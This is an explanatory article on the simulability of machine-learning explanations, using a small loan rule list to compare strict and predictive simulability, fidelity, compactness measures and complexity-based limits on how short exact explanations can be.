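# Simulability of explanations: whether a person can compute a model's output from its explanation

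## Models, explanations and a small loan example

The simulability of an explanation is the degree to which a reader can use it to work out a machine-learning model's output on a given input. The idea is part of interpretable machine learning, the research field concerned with models that people can understand. It applies, for example, to a four-line set of lending rules and to the reasons a language model writes for its own answer.

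*Machine Learning in a Nutshell for Software Engineers*, a textbook chapter, defines machine learning as the part of artificial intelligence that deals with learning functions from observations. The learned function is the model, and it gives an output for every input. A learning algorithm uses past cases, usually with the correct answer attached to each, to set the constants in a structure that the designers chose beforehand. These constants might be the thresholds in a chain of if-then statements or the entries of the matrices in a neural network. After training, the software that contains the model only evaluates the function. For example, a fraud detector takes the details of a card payment and returns "fraud" or "no fraud", and a captioning model takes an image and returns a sentence. Practitioners call such outputs predictions even when they don't concern the future. Learned models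 also tend to be deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output, so the question of what the model will output has one right answer.

### The loan model

Suppose a lender decides on applications with a model that has three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has missed a payment, whether the applicant has a high income, and whether the applicant has high debt. The output is "approve" or "refuse", and the model is this rule list:

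```
if missed payment, refuse
else if high income, approve
else if high debt, refuse
else approve
```

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The first rule that matches decides the output. Molnar (2025) calls this a decision list in *Decision Rules*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, and points out that the format solves two problems. The first is that rules can overlap. An applicant with a missed payment and a high income matches both of the first two rules, which give opposite answers, and the output is "refuse" because that rule comes first. The second is that sometimes no rule applies, in which case the default gives the output.

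Rule lists as short as this one occur in practice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that an algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs, in bail and parole decisions. The rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

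The loan model can also be a decision tree, which applies one test to the input at a time. Each result determines the next test, until the path reaches a leaf, which holds the output.

```
missed payment?
├── yes: refuse
└── no: high income?
        ├── yes: approve
        └── no: high debt?
                ├── yes: refuse
                └── no: approve
```

This tree has depth three because its longest path contains three tests. One branch of every test leads directly to a leaf, so *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on explanations that make unfair models look fair, describes a rule list as a comb-shaped tree. *Sparse Density Trees and Lists* (2015) calls it a "one-sided tree". Any tree can also be written as a rule list, although some trees become more complicated when converted.

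The rule list and the tree both output "refuse" for an applicant who has not missed a payment, does not have a high income and has high debt. In the rule list, the first two conditions are false and the third is true, so the output is "refuse" and the reader never reaches the default. In the tree, the reader makes the same three tests in the same order, taking the "no" branch at the top, the "no" branch at income and the "yes" branch at debt, where the leaf reads "refuse".

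A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and, for a yes/no output, compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression, the most familiar linear model for yes/no questions, also converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, but the answer still changes where the total crosses zero. The loan model can be written as a linear model that starts with 1 point, adds 2 for a high income, subtracts 2 for high debt, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves if the total is above zero. With three yes/no inputs, there are only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole function fits in a table.

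| Missed payment | High income | High debt | Points | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1 | approve |
| no | no | yes | −1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 3 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | approve |
| yes | no | no | −3 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | −5 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | −1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | −3 | refuse |

Linear models with few terms and whole-number points are called scoring systems, and Rudin notes that physicians have developed hundreds of them. The loan model can be written as a rule list, a tree or a scoring system, but not every model can. For example, a tree that approves applicants when exactly one of two conditions holds cannot be converted to points, because no choice of two weights and a constant reproduces that pattern.

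### What counts as an explanation

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical properties that researchers ascribe to explanations. They define an explanation as "the information provided from the model to the user". They deliberately don't require the information to be complete or to let the user do anything in particular, because those are properties to measure afterwards. They write the model as *f*, its output for an input *x* as *f(x)*, and the explanation as *E(f)*, or *E(f, x)* if it depends on the input. They sort explanations into three families.

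A function-based explanation turns an input into an output. The loan rule list, the tree and the points formula are all explanations of this kind. A person can use one to compute an output and compare it with the model's output.

Feature attributions identify the inputs that played a key role in producing an output. A full attribution gives each input a score, which can be negative in some methods. For the refused applicant above, the points formula gives a simple attribution in which high debt contributed −2 and the other two inputs contributed nothing. People often see only the top-ranked inputs. This feature list names the inputs that mattered, with or without weights, but gives no rule for combining them. Subhash and colleagues observe that attributions alone do not provide a way to get from an input to an output.

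Example-based explanations consist of cases. The lender might show the refused applicant several earlier applicants with similar finances, all of whom the model refused. For some models, this is very close to the actual computation. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a classifier that finds the most similar images in its collection and returns their most common label, so showing those images fully explains the prediction.

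An explanation can also be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering its output on one input. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) make nearly the same distinction in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, but they include small deviations from the input in the local case. The complete loan tree is a global explanation. The single path that an applicant takes through it is a local one, such as "refused, because there was no missed payment, no high income, and high debt". Paths that end earlier cover more kinds of applicant. This path covers one of the eight kinds, whereas "refused, because of a missed payment" covers four.

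A large model can therefore still yield a short explanation for each person, a possibility Rudin raises for rule-based models in general. An explanation's scope, whether local or global, is also independent of its family. A linear formula that describes a complicated model only for cases close to one applicant's is function-based but local. A ranking of inputs by how much each one matters on average over a whole dataset is global, although nobody could compute a decision from it.

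### Explanations fitted after the fact

The four lines of the loan model are both the model and its explanation, which Subhash and colleagues write as *E(f) = f*. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call such models transparent; Molnar calls them interpretable by design. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reserve the words "fully interpretable" for models whose whole calculation people can understand, such as decision trees and linear models with few terms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues stress that people can no longer understand the whole calculation if a tree or linear model grows too large or its inputs become too obscure, and that this limit depends on the reader.

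The opposite is a black box. Rudin says a function can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is a trade secret. A neural network can be too complicated because one prediction can take millions of multiplications. She considers COMPAS a black box only because it is secret, since its documentation indicates that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

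When a model is opaque, researchers often explain it post hoc, using a separate method after training. One common approach is to run the model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a small decision tree or rule list to reproduce them. Suppose the lender used a neural network and had produced the four loan rules this way. A reader could still follow the rules and get "refuse" for the same applicant, but that would be the output of the rules, and the network might have approved the loan.

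Rudin argues that such a gap is unavoidable because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. This shows that a perfect copy would make the black box redundant, but it doesn't rule out a perfect copy. The gap still matters in practice, because an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and a reader who has only the explanation cannot tell which inputs those are.

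Two models can also agree on outputs but work in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a fitted model can use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS does not use it.

The field is still divided between the two approaches. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) presents models that are interpretable from the start as a "contrasting paradigm" to post-hoc explanation. A reader can compute the model's actual output from an interpretable model, but only an estimate of it from a post-hoc explanation, however carefully the reader works.

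### Why anyone would compute an output themselves

People may have reason to compute a model's output themselves even when, as with the loan model, a computer can do it faster. Slack and colleagues, who had 1,000 people try such computations, give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learned model. The attorney may want to check that the score was calculated correctly, and may also want to argue about how much small changes in the facts about the client would have changed it.

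Both tasks are easy with the loan rules. If the refused applicant shows that the entry for high debt was a clerical error, the third rule no longer applies and the default gives the correct output, "approve", so the error decided the case. A person can see from the rules just as quickly that the same error would have made no difference for an applicant with a missed payment.

According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a parole board in New York State turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. He then found a mistake in one of the inputs. Because the company treated the weights as proprietary, he could not explain how the mistake had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. He went back before the board with the same faulty score and won parole by arguing his case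 despite it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude from his case that letting defendants see their own data is not enough and that the scoring mechanism must be open too.

Such mistakes are probably not rare. If clerks enter 130 items per questionnaire and have an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

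Secrecy was the obstacle for Rodríguez, and publishing the program might have been enough to remove it. With a working copy, a lawyer could have entered the corrected answer and read the new score without understanding the arithmetic. Computing by hand becomes important when the person affected has a description of the model but can't run it, or when the software itself is in doubt, since rerunning a faulty program repeats the fault. It also suits people who have to decide on the spot. Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that a judge could memorise the simplest models for predicting reoffending and work out the risk without a calculator.

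## What simulability means

Later surveys repeat the definition of this kind of hand computation from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton suggests that people fully understand a model only if they can take an input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable time", step through every calculation that leads to the output. The parameters are the constants set during training, such as the points in the loan formula. For the refused applicant, whose only relevant fact is high debt, a reader starts at 1, subtracts 2, gets −1 and answers "refuse". Lipton calls the property simulatability, as do most papers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note in a footnote that the shorter spelling, simulability, isn't in current English dictionaries.

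Lipton gives no figure for "reasonable". He concedes that the term is subjective, but adds that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. In *The Complexity of Human Computation*, Blum and Vempala (2017) set explicit time limits for a different task, working out passwords in one's head. They count a method as humanly usable, roughly, if a motivated person can memorise the secret key in less than an hour and then turn a website's name into a password in less than a minute.

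### From carrying out steps to predicting outputs

Lipton's definition applies to models, but Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments that apply to any kind of explanation. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The explanation may be the model itself or something a post-hoc method produced for a black box. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses forward simulation to score explanations of a bird classifier. When the classifier misidentifies a bird, participants pass the trial only if they choose the same wrong species.

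Predicting a model's output does not require calculating it. A person with the loan rules would probably apply them, while a person with a folder of past refusals would judge by resemblance, and the experimenter would score both in the same way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, placed accurate human predictions of a model's behaviour at the core of interpretable machine learning. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, defined a model as simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs".

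Hase and Bansal point out a flaw in the original task: an explanation of one output often reveals that output, so a person can copy the answer. They therefore test people on new inputs, which the explanations don't cover. They also changed Doshi-Velez and Kim's other task, counterfactual simulation. In the original version, which *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) still describes, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal change the input themselves and ask for the model's new output, which is easier to run on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version for language models. For the refused applicant, the original question would be "What would get this loan approved?" and Hase and Bansal's would be "Would the model approve if the debt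 were low?"

### Strict and predictive simulability

Researchers now use "simulability" in two senses. An explanation has strict simulability if a reader can compute the model's output by following a procedure stated in the explanation. It has predictive simulability if readers predict the output more accurately with the explanation than without it, whatever reasoning they use.

Lipton, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, all use the strict sense. Slack and colleagues define simulatability as a person's ability to run a model and get the correct output. The benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a human can inspect the whole model and calculate its output. *On Cognitive Preferences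 and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) measures much the same thing under the name comprehensibility, and calls one model more comprehensible than another if users make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

Hase and Bansal use the predictive sense, as do Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures simulability in this sense by comparing two simulators, meaning the people or models that do the predicting. One learns from examples with explanations, the other learns without explanations, and the score is the difference between their accuracies. Doshi-Velez and Kim's tasks fit either sense because they don't specify the reader's method.

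A defence attorney who wants to check a risk score needs strict simulability. When the model is a large neural network, nobody can do the calculation, so only predictive simulability is possible. The strict definition does not restrict models to human level in general, because people can follow rules they could not have found themselves. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that people who could not learn a certain concept from examples could apply the definition correctly once a learning system had supplied it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, objects that the strict definition admits only models at or below human level. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. If people could simulate a powerful version step by step, they could also beat it. The objection is fair for programs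 that need millions of steps per move, but not for all simulable models.

### A definition in parts

Let *f* be the model, *e* the explanation and *x* an input drawn from some stated range. A reader *R* has *e*, *x* and a time budget, and returns either an output or "cannot tell". Two shares then describe how simulable *e* makes *f*:

```
coverage  = share of inputs on which R gives an answer
agreement = share of those answers that equal f(x)
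```

Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed nearly the same quantities. They define coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, precision as how accurate those predictions are, and effort as the work involved, which the time budget limits here. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) likewise lets annotators mark an input as unsimulatable.

Suppose the loan applicants are spread evenly over the eight kinds, and the explanation is "the model refuses everyone who has missed a payment". A careful reader answers for the four kinds with a missed payment and says "cannot tell" for the rest, so coverage is 50% and agreement is 100%. A reader who has to answer every time might guess "approve" for the other four kinds and be right about three of them, which raises coverage to 100% and lowers agreement to 87.5%. Always guessing "refuse" with no explanation would be right 62.5% of the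 time. By the predictive measure, the explanation therefore adds 25 percentage points, even though it states no procedure for half the applicants.

If only agreement were reported, explanations that apply to almost nothing would score well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule so specific that only the explained case satisfies it is perfectly precise and useless. Hase and Bansal address this by having people answer on every input, which is simpler but mixes guesses with conclusions. Offering a "cannot tell" option is also imperfect, because people can misjudge where an explanation applies. A linear formula fitted around one applicant may be accurate for similar applicants, but Ribeiro and colleagues observe that it is not easy to know how similar they must be. They prefer if-then rules for local explanations because the conditions state where each rule applies.

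Strict simulability requires that the explanation state a procedure, that the reader can finish it within the time budget, and that the result match the model's output. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, as in the following cases, where the budget is one minute.

| What the reader has | States a procedure? | Answer within a minute? | Agrees with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
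| The four loan rules, which are the model | yes | yes | yes |
| A 10,000-rule list, which is the model | yes | no, for most inputs | yes, if anyone finished |
| Four rules fitted to a neural network | yes | yes | not always |
| Years of experience with the model | no | yes | usually |

A reader who runs out of time says "cannot tell", which lowers coverage. Agreement falls when the explanation matches the model poorly, but also when the reader makes arithmetic mistakes. An experimenter can tell these two causes apart by having a computer carry out the procedure on the same inputs.

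### Simulable by whom, with what, and for which inputs

The two shares depend on the explanation, the reader, the tools, the inputs and the amount of error the purpose allows.

Muggleton and colleagues define their formal measure relative to a stated human population. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that expertise affects how people group the parts of an explanation. A clinician may treat several conditions as one familiar group, while other readers have to handle each separately. The time available depends on the explanation's purpose. A bedside decision has to be quick, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on an explanation.

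Researchers define simulability in similar ways but disagree about which tools a person may use. Belle and Papantonis describe a person calculating the decision "simply by thought". In the test by Muggleton and colleagues, people study the rules briefly and then apply them without seeing them again. Slack and colleagues speak of running a model "independently of a computer", but they gave participants a worksheet with a box for every intermediate result and suggested typing the last formula into a search engine. A logistic regression with five decimal weights is manageable on that worksheet, but few people could compute it from memory.

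The range of inputs matters because some inputs take longer to simulate than others. Slack and colleagues show a tree that reaches its output for one input at depth five, after 17 elementary operations, and for another at depth ten, after 32. A reader with time for 20 operations could simulate the tree only on the first input, so coverage would depend on how common inputs like the first are.

Ribeiro and colleagues aim for rules that hold in about 95% of the cases they cover. That accuracy might be enough for someone who wants a general sense of how a lender's model behaves. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to show that the lender miscalculated, because a mismatch between the rule and the lender's decision could be one of the 5% of cases where the rule fails.

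### Lipton's argument about model classes

Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, although many papers describe them that way as a class. All three can grow too large for anyone to simulate, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than these large models.

The arithmetic supports Lipton's argument. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output needs eight multiplications, plus some additions and a simple rule at each unit. A linear model with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiplications. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise count a single perceptron, the smallest kind of neural network, as simulatable and exclude rule systems with too many rules. Trees fit the argument less well because, as Lipton notes, the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path that one input takes through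 it.

*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) nevertheless ranks whole classes of models. It places trees among the most simulatable, "especially when the trees are shallow and simple", and logistic regression in the middle. It places multilayer networks very low because one prediction can take thousands of matrix calculations. These reasons are about size, so the ranking is compatible with Lipton's argument if it describes models of the sizes people usually train.

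However, this argument compares large models of one class with small models of another without considering whether they do the same job. A network with eight multiplications can't replace one with millions. Lipton similarly concedes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks. A model's class therefore can't establish that it is simulable, but experiments may still show that class affects how large a model has to be to do a given task well.

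### Meaningful parts and understandable training

Lipton describes three levels at which a model can be transparent. Simulability concerns the model as a whole. Decomposability concerns its parts, and requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, which provably reaches a unique solution for linear models but has no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

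Later authors have changed the meaning of "algorithmic transparency". Belle and Papantonis apply the term to how a model produces its output. Their example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its class. Anyone can understand that procedure, but nobody could carry it out by hand over a million stored cases, so a classifier with that many cases is algorithmically transparent in their sense but not simulable.

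Lipton's definitions allow a model to be simulatable without being decomposable or algorithmically transparent, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that the levels are nested, so that every simulatable model has both other properties. The loan rules would be just as easy to apply if they had come from a search procedure that no mathematician could analyse. The parts don't have to mean anything to the person either. Slack and colleagues labelled the inputs of their models with letters such as *a* and *b*, to keep participants from using outside knowledge. A person can check whether *a* is below −80 without knowing what *a* measures. Lipton says that anonymous inputs rule out decomposability, but the tree is still strictly simulable for anyone who has the input values on paper.

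Meaningless names cause problems in other settings. Applicants can't look up their own value of *a* if nobody tells them what *a* stands for. Muggleton and colleagues found that unnamed concepts in a set of rules affected how well people applied them in a test that relied on memory.

The anonymous tree is also relevant to whether simulating a model amounts to understanding it. Hase and Bansal value simulatability because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, reply in effect that replicating a process doesn't imply understanding it. They cite the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. They also cite evidence that people without technical training who see a drawing of a decision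 tree wrongly think the test at the top uses the most important input. Such people could still follow every path correctly. Sokol and Flach seem right about simulability in the strict sense, which requires only that a reader follow instructions. Successful prediction is better evidence of understanding, but only if the reader's skill comes from the explanation.

### Simulability and fidelity

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the output computed from an explanation equals the model's output. A computer can measure it without a reader. If the explanation gives an output for every input and the reader makes no mistakes, the reader's agreement with the model equals fidelity. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose a rule list matches a neural network on 90% of inputs, and a reader applies the rules correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the rules match the network. With yes/no outputs,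 the reader's answer equals the network's on 86% of inputs. The rules and the reader are both right on 85.5% of inputs, and the reader's mistake cancels the rules' error on the other 0.5%.

Low fidelity doesn't reduce coverage. If the four rules fitted to the lender's network matched it on only 60% of inputs, coverage would still be 100%. The rule list itself is simulable, but it doesn't make the network simulable. A claim of simulability therefore has to specify which model's outputs the reader is supposed to compute.

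Many papers discuss faithfulness instead, which is whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decision process. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) says that simulatability can count as a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model does the predicting. Poché and colleagues contrast the two, because an explanation can reflect the decision process accurately and still be useless to its reader. Their view seems the better one. An explanation can also predict outputs well while misdescribing the process, as Rudin argued about the linear model that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* treats simulation tests as evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility. A good score suggests that both are adequate, but a bad score doesn't show which one is missing.

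### Readers who already know the model

A loan officer who has watched the lender's network for ten years might predict 95% of its decisions without being able to state a rule. The network is highly predictable to her, but it is not strictly simulable, because she has no procedure to carry out or pass on to a colleague. Her accuracy is also not evidence for the quality of an explanation that the lender gives her today. Even a perfect explanation could improve her accuracy by only five percentage points, whereas the same explanation might add 30 for a new colleague.

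Experiments show milder versions of this. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted a neural network's outputs with 63% accuracy on film reviews and 71% on census records before they saw any explanation. The researchers had balanced the cases so that knowing the true answer would not help. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the possible classes. On several datasets, these simulators matched more than 70% of the tested model's outputs. Half of the tested model's outputs were errors, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have matched only 50%. The simulators must therefore have matched at least 40% of the model's errors without being shown any of them.

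A reader could therefore predict a model's output with 70% accuracy even if the explanation contributed nothing. For this reason, the predictive definition compares accuracy with and without the explanation, and the result applies only to readers who start with similar knowledge.

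## How simulability differs from compactness

Comparing readers' accuracy with and without an explanation requires recruiting them, which takes time and money. Many researchers instead report an explanation's size, which a computer can measure. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic scores for explanations and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Size is the third largest group, with 51 references. Dembinsky and colleagues consider automatic scores useful proxies, but say they cannot replace tests of whether an explanation helps people in practice.

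Compactness is how small an explanation is, or how little effort it takes to read. Subhash and colleagues define it by cognitive effort, because people are more likely to accept and use an explanation that requires less of it. But most of the formulas they found in the literature measure some kind of size as a proxy.

### Measures of size

The usual measures depend on the form of the explanation. For rules, Subhash and colleagues list the number of rules, the length of the longest condition, the total number of conditions, and the number of distinct concepts, or "cognitive chunks", that the rules use. An online catalogue from DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, adds the depth and number of nodes of a tree, the number of words in a text and the size of a file in bytes. The loan model has these sizes:

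| Form | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Points formula | weights other than zero | 3 |
| Decision tree | depth | 3 |
| Decision tree | nodes, counting tests and leaves | 7 |
| Rule list | rules before the default | 3 |
| Rule list as text | words | 16 |
| Rule list as text | file size | 93 bytes |

Two formulas are common for feature attributions. One gives the smallest number of features that someone must hold fixed to keep the model's output within a chosen tolerance, whatever values the other features take. For the refused applicant, that number is two, because the model refuses anyone with high debt and without a high income, whether or not they missed a payment. If only the high debt stays fixed, the model refuses three of the four remaining kinds of applicant, so a tolerance of 30% would reduce the number to one.

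The other formula is entropy, which measures how evenly the importance divides among the features. It turns each feature's score into a share of the total, ignoring minus signs, and combines the shares *p* as follows:

```
entropy = − sum of p × ln(p)
```

An applicant's missed payment, high income and high debt have scores of −4, +2 and −2. Ignoring signs, their shares of the total are 50%, 25% and 25%. The entropy of these shares is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. It would be zero if one feature had all the importance. Subhash and colleagues call the formula convenient to compute, but warn that it may not match what people find complex.

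Entropy also doesn't indicate whether a person can compute the output. If the lender started every applicant at 3 points instead of 1, the model would approve the refused applicant, but all the scores and entropies would stay the same.

### Compact or large, simulable or not

An explanation can be compact, simulable, both or neither. The loan rules are both, since they are 16 words long and a person can work out the result for any applicant with at most three tests.

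A full binary tree of depth 10 is large but simulable. It has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but each input passes through only ten of the tests. At five seconds per test, a reader can compute the output in 50 seconds, although reading all the tests would take about 85 minutes.

An explanation can be compact without being simulable, for example because it doesn't state a procedure for computing the output. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the decision depended on "payments, income, debt". If each input and the decision are yes/no, there are 256 possible models, and 218 of them use all three inputs. The list fits all 218, so the applicant can't compute the decision from it.

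The other reason is that a short procedure can take too long for a person to carry out. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a fixed table of instructions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that a machine with five internal states and two symbols, if it halts when started on a blank tape, does so within 47,176,870 steps. The machine that reaches this maximum has an instruction table with only ten entries. The table is a complete and exact explanation of what the machine writes, and each step is easy, but a person doing one step per second without a break would need about a year and a half.

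Computer weather forecasts are neither simulable nor compact. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, defines an explanation as an algorithm together with an input, so a forecasting program and its sensor data explain a forecast of 19°C for Tokyo. Dowek finds this paradoxical, because the program is large, its run is long, and nobody can trace the calculation step by step. Each step seems to contain a bit of explanation, but people can't put the bits together. He therefore adds that a good explanation needs a short program and a fast run, and that an explanation becomes deeper as the program gets shorter or the run gets faster.

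These two criteria don't always give a ranking. The ten-entry instruction table is shorter than the tree with 1,023 tests but takes far longer to run, and Dowek doesn't say how to weigh length against running time. He also suggests a possible threshold: the program and its input should be shorter than the statement they explain. Because this threshold concerns only length, it would admit short programs that no person could finish running.

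A reader can sometimes predict the output of a long procedure without carrying it out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, mention a one-line program that writes "01" a million times. Anyone can see that the last digit is 1 without performing a million steps. Dowek has a similar example in arithmetic. Long multiplication shows that 12,345,679 × 36 is 444,444,444, but a person who knows that 12,345,679 × 9 is 111,111,111 only has to multiply that by 4. In both cases, the reader has replaced the stated procedure with a faster one. An explanation that stated the shortcut would be strictly simulable, while the original only lets a clever reader predict the output. Some calculations have no known shortcut, such as Dowek's example of multiplying two arbitrary numbers, 7,678 × 3,706.

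### Total size and running time

Because a decision tree can be far larger than any one path through it, Lipton suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one output. How these two quantities are related depends on the form of explanation.

A linear formula uses every weight in every calculation, so a formula with 50 weights needs 50 multiplications, and its running time equals its size. In a tree or rule list, an input meets each test at most once and usually skips most of them, so a tree with ten tests never needs more than ten and can need far fewer. A program with loops can repeat the same line any number of times, so its size doesn't limit its running time. For example, a ten-entry instruction table can run for 47 million steps.

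A small tree, rule list or complete linear formula is therefore always quick to run, provided that each test or multiplication is easy. Large explanations can be quick too, and two explanations with the same number of tests can take very different amounts of time to run. For example, a list of 1,023 one-condition rules contains as many tests as the full tree of depth 10. If applicants are spread evenly over the list's 1,024 possible endings, a reader needs about 512 tests on average, compared with ten in the tree.

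Which quantity matters depends on the reader's task. An attorney checking one risk score has to follow only one path, so the running time matters. Total size matters to someone who has to memorise the model. It also matters to an auditor checking whether any path penalises a particular group, who may have to read every path. Lipton's strictest idea of transparency, that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", also concerns total size.

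### How short an exact explanation can be

An explanation that lets a reader compute every output must contain enough information to determine those outputs, which sets a minimum length. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves such a minimum for standalone explanations, which take inputs and produce outputs, and which people can check without access to the original model. The behaviour a standalone explanation has to reproduce is a finite record of inputs and outputs.

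The proof starts by counting everything that a reader needs in order to use the explanation. Besides the visible rule, this can include code that translates the inputs into the rule's terms, a way to decide which rule applies where, a list of corrections, and a certificate for checking the result. Because someone can apply this whole package mechanically, a programmer can compile it into a simulator, here meaning a program that reproduces the record. The programmer only has to add some fixed code that runs the package. The resulting program can't be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour, so

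```
length of the package ≥ length of the shortest program − a constant
```

where the constant covers the fixed code. The paper also reports experiments on a variety of models, in which adding the omitted parts made the explanations much larger than they had appeared. Its recommendation is to report the size of the whole package and not just of the visible rule.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, reaches a similar result using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model *f*, written *K(f)*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f*. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *f*. Rao proves that any explanation whose own complexity is clearly below *K(f)* must disagree with the model on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because *K(f)* would not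 be the shortest length if a shorter program gave the same output as the model on every input.

Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true only if "the model itself" means its shortest program, not the model as the developer stores it. Suppose a neural network with a million weights makes the same decisions as the four loan rules for all eight kinds of applicant. The rules explain its outputs perfectly and are thousands of times shorter. *K(f)* is tiny because the function is simple, even though the network uses a million weights to compute it. Nobody can calculate *K(f)* in general, so there is usually no way to know how much shorter an exact explanation could be than the stored model.

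Counting shows that few functions have short descriptions. A model with 20 yes/no inputs and a yes/no output has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and one bit for each is always enough to describe it. Rao notes that at most 2^(*k*+1) − 1 functions can have a program of *k* bits or fewer, because there are no more programs than that. So fewer than one in a thousand of the possible models have a description at least 11 bits shorter than 1,048,576 bits. But trained models are not random picks from the possible models, because learning algorithms fit patterns in data, and a function with patterns often has a short description. For example, a full decision tree of depth 10 that can test any of the 20 inputs at each node needs only about 5,400 bits.

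### Explanations of systems with random outputs

Chat models and image generators often choose their outputs partly at random, so an exact explanation has to give the probability of each output. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute these probabilities from it to any desired precision. Let *Q(y|x)* be the probability that the system gives to output *y* on input *x*, and let *C(y|x)* be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their theorem is

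```
average of −log Q(y|x) + average explanation length ≥ average of C(y|x)
```

with all lengths in bits. The averages cover the inputs that the system receives in use and the correct outputs for them. The first term is small when the system performs well, because it then gives the correct outputs a high probability.

The inequality is easiest to understand in terms of compression. Someone with the explanation can compute the probabilities and use them to build a code that gives short codewords to likely outputs. In such a code, the correct output takes about −log *Q(y|x)* bits. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct the output, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it.

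Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They do not define interpretability and assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short.

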